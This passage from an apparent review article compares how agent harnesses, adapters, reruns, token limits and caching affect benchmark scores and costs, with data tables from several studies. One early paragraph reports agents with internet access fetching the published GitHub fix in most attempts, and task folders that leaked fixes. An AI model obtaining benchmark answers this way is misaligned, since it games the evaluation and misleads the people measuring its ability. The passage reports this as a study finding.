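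The largest distortion in the study came from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. SWE-bench requires a patch, but OpenClaw is a general assistant that wasn't designed to produce one. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch out as text, and 69% of its patches had errors that prevented them from being applied. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the 350 tasks with this adapter. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then extracted the changes, which raised the pass rate to 71.2% with the same model and harness. If two harnesses have adapters of unequal quality, the difference in their scores may mostly reflect the adapters.

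Some agents can also find the answers. Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with internet access, and in 312 of 439 attempts the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those results and ran everything again offline. Zheng and colleagues found that many task folders still contained the project's later history, including the fix. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 8 points. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that the official agent for an airline customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its prompt.

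A token limit can separate harnesses that otherwise score about the same. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 repair tasks, the three harnesses Liu and Han tested scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. When they counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. They applied this limit after the runs had finished, so the agents couldn't adapt to it, but a limit enforced during the runs could favour the same harnesses.

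Finally, many comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged combination on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Comparing more harnesses widens the gap that chance alone would produce between the best and worst scores. If seven equally good harnesses each ran once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, that gap would average about 4 points. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each entry attempts every task five times. Tuning and settings are more likely causes there.

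### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated the runs for five of the models in all three harnesses and for the other two in at least one. All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take an hour or more, and four also attempted 445 easier tasks from the same benchmark.

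On the hard tasks, each harness had the highest pass rate with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points. The table shows the differences on the larger set in points, with the 90% interval in brackets. (Claude Opus 5.5 completed 391 of these tasks in all three harnesses.)

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
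|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a difference of more than 5 points is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model.

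The same pattern holds for individual tasks. On the hard tasks, switching the harness changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as a rerun, while switching the model changed 26%. Pass rates change less because newly passing tasks often offset newly failing ones.

A harness that is good at particular tasks should win the same ones again in a rerun. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each round. It was the same harness both times in 5 of those cases, which is about what chance would give. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

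The results were similar outside software repair, though only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals ruled out differences of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagree on about six of them. Only these six help to decide which harness is better, since both runs passed or both failed the rest. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is

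$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3.1\%$$

This is just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five disagreements the probability is 6.25%, so the result would not be significant even if all five favored the same side.

At this rate of disagreement, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points as reliably would take roughly four times as many tasks, far more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

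Harness comparisons need reruns even when the set of tasks is large. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart in the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks and 3.4 points apart in the second. The second difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, so someone who had made only that run would have reported a harness effect. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

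### Two differences larger than chance

OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is the best-supported harness effect in the study. In 34 attempts, the model hit OpenCode's reply-length limit, which ended the run, and 33 of those attempts failed. With Claude Code, replies hit a limit in 52 attempts, but the harness prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt to the limit.

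When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same prompt to continue and reran 41 of the affected tasks, the pass rate rose only from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could be chance. Raising the length limit on 73 tasks increased the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain just short of statistical significance. Cut-off replies probably explain part of the deficit, but some of the affected tasks were hard for the model anyway.

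With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, solving 27 in each run while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This lead is less certain because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, and the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

### Dividing the variation among its sources

Wang and colleagues took a different approach and divided up all the variation in scores. They ran five openly released models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. They describe the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as a sum:

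$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same for harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the difference between the average for model $m$ with harness $h$ and the sum $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. Finally, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run and the average for that pair.

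Suppose that model A scores 0.60 in the first harness and 0.50 in the second, while model B scores 0.30 and 0.40 (these numbers are invented). Both harnesses average 0.45, so $\beta_h$ is zero for each, and ranking them by average score would show a tie. But model A does better in the first harness and model B does better in the second, and the interaction is 0.05 in size for every model-harness pair.

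To get the shares, Wang and colleagues squared each term and added up the squares over all runs. Every model ran in every harness equally often, so the four sums add up to the total variation:

$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E$$

On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and reruns for 18%. The harness mattered most for questions about a long patient history, where it accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% including the interaction. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scores on these questions ranged from 0.36 in ZeroClaw to 0.80 in Claude Code. On clinical data work, where success was rare, reruns accounted for 40% of the variation and the model for 36%.

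The combined 24% for the harness and the interaction is probably somewhat too high. Averaging only three runs leaves some rerun noise, which inflates the shares attributed to other factors. By the usual correction, this noise would produce about half of the interaction's 12% and a little over a tenth of the harness's 12%.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses a study includes. For example, adding a very weak model would raise the model's share even with the same harnesses. On the patient histories, changing the model mattered more than changing the harness when Wang and colleagues used all five models, but less when they used only three. The harness share of 12% is therefore specific to the models and harnesses tested and can't be generalized to all agents.

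### Missing answers and wrong answers

Much of the difference between harnesses in the medical study came from runs that never delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on the clinical calculations and the patient histories, with five models each. In nine of the ten combinations of task and model, the harnesses differed more in how often they delivered an answer than in their scores on the questions that all five harnesses answered. Those scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the answer rates differed by as much as 0.54. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation attempts.

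This comparison may understate differences in quality, because the questions that every harness answered are likely to be the easier ones. Still, a user can address missing answers, for example by extending the time limit or adding a check that the file exists. A single average score would hide whether a harness answered wrongly or ran out of time.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled study, also found a large gap. It compared three agent loops with five models on 139 questions for general assistants. One was a standard ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct.

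This 28-point gap leaves out attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool. The crashes mostly affected the two loops with a planning stage, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true effect probably lies in between, because counting the crashes penalizes loops for a connection fault, while leaving them out may remove questions that needed a lot of reading on the web.

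The loops also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Both of those loops gave Opus similar gains over ReAct, so the tools could explain part of the advantage. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have increased the benefit of a loop that forces the model to plan. With GPT-5.5, the best and worst loops were only 6 points apart on the same questions.

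### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how different the harnesses are. Liu and Han compared three mature coding harnesses, while Starace compared loops with different basic designs. Zheng and colleagues' main experiment shows how the choice of harnesses to compare affects the results within one study. They ran seven harnesses with three models on 350 repair tasks, three times each, and gave every harness a full adapter.

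| Model | Gap between best and worst harness | Gap without GenericAgent and its tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |

GenericAgent, which aims to use few tokens, had the lowest score with all three models. If we exclude GenericAgent and the version tuned by Meta-Harness, two of the three gaps are close to what Liu and Han found. The third, 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, shows that a result from one model may not apply to another.

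The effect of changing the harness also depends on the kind of task. SWE-bench grades the changes an agent leaves in the files, so an agent can pass without announcing that it has finished. The medical calculations and patient histories require a separate answer, which gives a harness another way to fail. Specialised harnesses can widen the gap further. On Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, a harness built for the benchmark scored higher than a general one in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks.

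Two mature harnesses using a capable model on software repairs can therefore reasonably be expected to differ by a few points at most. A much larger gap is a reason to look for a specific cause, such as cut-off replies, missing answers or a poor adapter, before crediting the harness's general design.

### Why extra steps cost more than a long preamble

Harnesses that reach similar scores can still use very different amounts of input. Suppose that the preamble contains $P$ tokens, each step adds $d$ tokens to the history, and the harness resends everything without compaction. The first call contains $P$ tokens, the second $P + d$, the third $P + 2d$, and so on. Over $n$ steps, the total input is

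$$nP + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

Input tokens from the preamble grow in proportion to the number of steps, while those from the history grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds $d = 2{,}000$ tokens to the history, a 50-step run with a 20,000-token preamble uses 3.45 million input tokens, and an 80-step run with a 2,000-token preamble uses 6.48 million. The harness with the shorter preamble costs more here because it takes more steps.

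We can check the formula against Liu and Han's measurements with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks. In this table, the preamble includes the task description, and the last two columns give total input per attempt.

| Harness | Preamble | Steps | Growth per step | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17,134 | 88 | 937 | 5.1 million | 6.6 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,382 | 80 | 648 | 2.2 million | 3.7 million |
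| OpenCode | 7,579 | 55 | 681 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million |

The formula gives the right order but underestimates the totals, probably because it uses typical values. A run twice the usual length costs about four times as much, so a few very long runs raise the average considerably.

The harnesses can rank differently with another model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. Mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens of the three harnesses, even though its preamble was by far the smallest.

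### How caching changes the bill

In an agent loop, each call normally repeats the previous input and adds $d$ tokens at the end, so most of the input qualifies for the lower price of cached tokens. With perfect caching, only $P + d(n-1)$ tokens in the whole run are new, and the rest are cheap. Liu and Han report that cached input costs 28.7% of the full price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Applied to the two example runs, those rates give the following costs, expressed as the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same:

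| | 50 steps, preamble of 20,000 | 80 steps, preamble of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total input | 3.45 million | 6.48 million |
| New tokens | 118,000 | 160,000 |
| Cost without caching | 3.45 million | 6.48 million |
| Cost with cached input at 28.7% | 1.07 million | 1.97 million |
| Cost with cached input at 3.3% | 0.23 million | 0.37 million |

Caching makes both runs much cheaper, but the longer one still costs more. Liu and Han found the same with real runs. When they priced each model's tokens at the other provider's rates, the three harnesses still ranked in the same order by cost.

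A harness benefits from caching only if it leaves the earlier part of the input unchanged. If it edits an old tool result or puts the current time near the top, the provider has to reprocess everything after that point. Compaction also causes reprocessing each time it rewrites the history.

Changing the harness can about double the cost of running the same model on the same tasks. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with Qwen 3.6-flash, OpenClaw and Nanobot each sent about 1.3 billion input tokens over the 350 tasks and produced similar amounts of output. OpenClaw got 97.4% of its input from the cache and cost $87, while Nanobot got 65.1% and cost $175. Nanobot also solved fewer tasks.

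### Measured differences in cost

The choice of harness affects cost more for some models than for others. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in another.

| Model and tasks | Dearest harness | Cheapest harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode | 3.2 and 4.0 in two runs |
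| HY4-Preview, hard tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.7 and 2.0 in two runs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard tasks | OpenCode | Claude Code | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts over two runs and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

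These ratios are far below the 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and Goose in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, but that gap is probably largely due to differences in how the two harnesses report tokens. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same way, so they are a better comparison. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax M2.5, at the same pass rates.

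In another example, from Kapoor and colleagues, one web agent cost $171 and another $1,577 for almost the same accuracy. The cheaper one ran GPT-5 and the more expensive one ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold difference partly reflects the models' prices.

### The same score from different failures

*The Scaffold Effect* also sorted the failures of its three harnesses by type. The table combines both models, with 100 attempts per harness.

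| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
| Stopped without a solution | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Submitted a wrong solution | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Reached the step limit | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Hung or crashed | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The paper describes a different failure pattern for each harness: Goose stops when stuck, OpenHands accepts plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode runs out of time. The failure counts support this description best for OpenHands. OpenCode's most common failure was the same as Goose's, and OpenCode had no step limit in this experiment, so it could not have failed by reaching one.

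The difference between OpenHands and the other two could matter more to a user than a few points of pass rate. Users can see when an agent stops without a solution, but they may not notice a wrong solution until someone checks it. OpenCode had about two steps per task in which it neither changed a file nor issued a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. Some of these steps may have been useful reasoning, but the user still has to wait and pay for them.

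### Newer releases that cost more

Updating a harness can increase costs without improving scores. Liu and Han cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness using the same model throughout. Token use nearly doubled, but the score did not rise significantly.

Liu and Han found a similar result when they ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code. The model solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current version. An attempt cost $0.73 in the old version and between $1.51 and $1.83 in the current one, mainly because the old version did not turn on extended reasoning by default.

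The updates may still have been useful, because new releases may add permissions, interfaces or fixes that a benchmark does not measure, and 45 tasks are too few to detect a small gain. But a team that pays by usage has good reason to compare the costs of the old and new releases before updating.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is public. It proposes that researchers run all models in one specified harness or every model in every harness.

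Testing models in only one harness takes fewer runs, but the result may hold only for that harness. In Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 8.5 points in Claude Code but by only 3.5 in OpenCode. Testing every model in every harness reveals such differences, but running seven models in three harnesses twice each takes 42 runs of the whole benchmark.

The paper also says that the harness can be as important as the model. This was true for the three models on Wang and colleagues' patient histories, but it is not typical of the controlled studies. There is still a case for disclosing the harness when its effect is smaller, because even a 5-point difference can change the order of a leaderboard.

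A name such as "Claude Code" is not enough to identify a harness, because popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. A useful report gives the exact version, the settings that differ from the defaults, the adapter, the limits on time, steps and tokens, and whether the agent had internet access. Costs are easier to compare if the report lists new input, cached input and output tokens separately, so that readers can recalculate the total when prices change.

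The most useful additions are a rerun and the outcome of every task, so that others can check which differences repeat. A rerun is cheap on a small benchmark; one run of the 45 hard tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost about $19.

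## Which harness suits which model?

In Wang and colleagues' medical study, the interaction between model and harness accounted for as much of the variation in scores as the harness alone. A harness can therefore help one model and hinder another, which a ranking by average score doesn't show. Several studies from 2026 tested enough model-harness pairs to find such cases, and some examined records of failed runs to look for the causes.

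### Twenty-two pairs on three benchmarks

*Finding the Right Fit* ran each of five models in four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen). It also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each of the 22 model-harness pairs attempted 120 general terminal tasks (TUA-Bench), 99 professional tasks (ALE-CLI) and 63 hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4), which gives 66 scores. The first two benchmarks award partial credit, but Terminal-Bench 4 is pass/fail. Scores are out of 100, with each model's best in bold.

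| Benchmark | Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Native harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | **68.9** |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | **66.4** | 63.7 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | **63.0** | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | **64.4** | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | **62.6** | – |
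| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | **54.3** |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | **58.5** | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| | GLM-5.3 | **51.7** | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | **54.9** | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | **51.2** | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | **57.1** | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | **60.3** | 54.0 | 55.6 |
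| | GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | **42.9** | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | **28.6** | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | **9.5** | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

The researchers counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between reruns, so small differences in the table mean little. The best harness changes from one benchmark to another for every model except Kimi K3, but some of those changes depend on very small score differences. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, GLM-5.3 solved 27 tasks in DeepSeek Harness and 26 in both OpenHands and openJiuwen.

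### When the better model depends on the harness

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and GPT solved 31. In Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's lead over GPT was therefore

$$\frac{36-31}{63} = +7.94 \text{ points in OpenHands}, \qquad \frac{19-38}{63} = -30.16 \text{ points in Pi}$$

Claude solved 17 fewer tasks and GPT seven more, which shifted the gap between them by 24 tasks, or about 38 points. GPT also led in DeepSeek Harness, in openJiuwen and when each model ran in its native harness, so Claude led only in OpenHands.

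Chance could explain Claude's lead in OpenHands but is unlikely to explain the whole shift. When Liu and Han reran hard repair tasks, about 13% of outcomes changed. At that rate, chance would typically change the gap between two models by about three tasks and the shift between two such gaps by about four.

A second study, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar reversal with more runs. It tested four models in Codex, OpenCode, Pi and Deep Agents, with four attempts at every task. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had a higher pass rate than MiniMax M3 in Codex (36.1% against 30.6%) but a lower one in OpenCode (32.2% against 62.8%). DeepSeek's pass rate stayed between 31% and 36% in all four harnesses, so almost all of the change came from MiniMax.

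Such reversals do not always happen. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research and development tasks, in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's native harness. The three models ranked in the same order each time. Rankings reverse only if the models are close in performance or one of them works badly in one of the harnesses.

### Kimi K3 in openJiuwen

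Kimi K3 is the most consistent case in the score table. It scored higher in openJiuwen than in its next best harness on all three benchmarks, by 5.61 points on TUA-Bench, 6.91 on ALE-CLI and 11.11 on Terminal-Bench 4. Removing the three tasks on each benchmark that most favoured openJiuwen would still leave leads of 3.11, 3.88 and 6.35 points, so a few lucky tasks do not explain the result. Across the benchmarks, Kimi scored higher in openJiuwen on 55 tasks, lower on 27 and the same on 200. If the harnesses were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

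openJiuwen's lead over Pi on ALE-CLI varied by field. It scored 24.8 points higher than Pi on 19 life-science tasks but 2.3 points lower on 18 computing and mathematics tasks.

openJiuwen is a framework without a ready-made coding agent, so the researchers assembled one from its components. For TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, they added a piece that reports the remaining time before each model call, which may have given openJiuwen a small advantage. They did not add it for ALE-CLI, where Kimi's lead was still almost seven points.

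### Measuring an interaction in Harness-Bench

The current version of Yao and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* has 274 general tasks and 26 multimodal ones, which involve images or other non-text material. Earlier papers cite a first version with different figures. All ten models attempted the general tasks in all seven harnesses, and seven models attempted the multimodal ones. Each combination of task, model and harness ran once.

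A program checks the finished work in three to seven parts, such as an updated database or a report that agrees with it. The score for task $i$ is

$$Q_i = g_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if part $j$ passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The factor $g_i$ is 0 if the agent did something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data, and 1 otherwise. A run that cleans up sales data correctly but fails on a report worth 0.21 therefore scores 0.79. A run gets full credit only if every part passes.

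These are the average scores on the general tasks, out of 100, with the harnesses ordered from best to worst on average:

| Model | OpenCode | Hermes | Codex | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Goose | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.2 | 69.8 | **73.1** | 71.6 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 68.5 | **69.6** | 64.2 | 67.5 |
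| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 | **69.5** | 68.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | **70.3** | 66.3 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.5 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 66.3 | **69.9** | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.0 | 67.3 | **69.5** | 64.3 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2 | 67.4 | **68.3** | 66.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | **69.5** | 68.2 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
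| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | **59.6** | 58.9 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | **65.1** | 61.8 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 25.9 | 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 |

The interaction residual is the same quantity as the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ in Wang and colleagues' analysis, the part of a pair's score that the averages do not predict:

$$I_{mh} = \bar Q_{mh} - \bar Q_{m\cdot} - \bar Q_{\cdot h} + \bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}$$

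$\bar Q_{mh}$ is the pair's score, $\bar Q_{m\cdot}$ the model's average over all harnesses, $\bar Q_{\cdot h}$ the harness's average over all models and $\bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}$ the overall average. For Kimi K3 in Claude Code, the calculation is

$$60.01 - 66.03 - 65.89 + 64.95 = -6.96$$

or −6.95 before rounding. Kimi scored seven points lower in Claude Code than its average and Claude Code's average would suggest. *Beyond Final Scores* points the same way for an earlier model, Kimi K2.7 Code, whose average over three runs was lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode or Kimi's own harness.

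A residual also depends on which other models are in the study. Qwen3.8-27B did so badly in Goose that it pulled down Goose's average, which made other models look unusually well suited to Goose. Without Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash's residual in Goose falls from +4.62 to +1.92, while Kimi's residual in Claude Code changes only from −6.95 to −6.06.

Which harness appears to suit a model also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues calculated residuals for how often a run ended normally and left something a program could grade, whether or not it was correct. Kimi K2.7 in Pi had the largest positive residual, +8.7 points. But on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several simulated days, the same pair completed 99% of its runs normally and scored 12 out of 100. Kimi scored 70 in OpenCode, although it completed fewer runs normally there.

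### How much a tailored choice gains

Yao and colleagues tested whether choosing a harness for each model improves results. They used some of the tasks to choose either one harness for all ten models or a separate one for each, then compared the two approaches on the remaining tasks. Choosing separately raised the rate of full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points, or about seven more completed tasks per model over the whole general set. The average score hardly changed, rising or falling by 0.14 points depending on how they split the tasks.

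A model can earn full credit much more often in one harness than in another, even when its average scores are close. GLM-5.3 averaged 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. For someone who can use a report only if every part is right, the choice of harness matters more than the average scores suggest. The 2.5-point gain was positive in all 20 repetitions of the test, but the repetitions only divided the same single runs differently, so they cannot show whether the gain would appear again in a rerun.

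Zhang and colleagues also found that sharing one harness across models lowered scores only slightly. For each model and benchmark, they expressed a harness's score as a percentage of the best harness's score, counting only runs that ended normally with a gradable result. Over three models and six benchmarks, OpenCode averaged 87.5%, Pi 77.1%, Codex 73.6% and Deep Agents 64.2%. For each model, they then picked a harness using the other two models and tested it on that model. They picked OpenCode every time. It was the best harness for MiniMax and Kimi, and was 2.7 points behind Codex for Qwen.

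Each model's best single harness reached only 87 to 91% of the score possible with the best harness for each benchmark. Some of that gap is luck, because the best harness for each benchmark was chosen after the results were known. But the gap suggests that a team with one main model and varied work would gain more from matching the harness to the task than to the model.

### Native harnesses against outside ones

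In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was often the best harness for Anthropic's models, but Codex was never the best for OpenAI's, even though a developer can tune its native harness to its own models. The table shows the difference in points between each native harness and the best of the four outside harnesses, and between each native harness and their average.

| Benchmark | Claude Code, against the best | Claude Code, against the average | Codex, against the best | Codex, against the average |
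|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +3.5 | +7.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| ALE-CLI | +1.1 | +4.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | −7.9 | +8.3 | −4.8 | +1.6 |

Comparing the native harness with the best of the four outside harnesses is a harsh test, because a user would have to know in advance which of the four would do best. The native harness beat the average outside harness in five of the six cases. This supports using a native harness by default, with more confidence for Claude than for GPT.

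Other results for Claude are mostly consistent with this. *EvoX* (2026), which proposes its own harness, found that Claude Code had the highest success rate with Claude Opus 5 (74.8%). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found Claude Code best for Claude Opus 4.8 on *PolyWorkBench*, a set of 67 multilingual office tasks. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's own harness. It used the older Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and measured the length of tasks each model could handle, based on how long they take humans.

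The evidence for Codex is more mixed. *EvoX* found it best for GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2%, while Li and colleagues found Hermes best for GPT-5.5. On the general tasks of *Harness-Bench*, Codex came fifth or sixth of the seven harnesses with each of OpenAI's three models, but first with both DeepSeek models. On the 26 multimodal tasks, it came first with two of OpenAI's models and second with the other.

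### Do stronger models need less harness?

*Harness-Bench* gives limited support to many developers' expectation that harnesses will matter less as models improve. The two models with low average scores, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were sensitive to the harness, but the data provide little evidence about differences among the strong models. Across all ten models, those with higher averages varied less across the seven harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. (At −1, each stronger model would vary less than every weaker one.) Without Qwen3.8-27B the correlation is −0.67. Without either weak model it is −0.52, which could easily be chance with only eight models.

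The pattern does not hold for full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its rate of full credit ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes. Across the ten models, the correlation between average score and the variation in full credit was +0.16.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea within two model families, running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (eight tasks) with the strongest. That change is weak evidence on its own. With DeepSeek, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

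Larger and more open-ended tasks gave the opposite result. On 70 tasks from ProgramBench, in which the agent rebuilds a whole program, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full 200 tasks, they scored 8.8 and 7.3 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, which has 54 varied tasks that require working with existing repositories, again only the stronger models in each family benefited.

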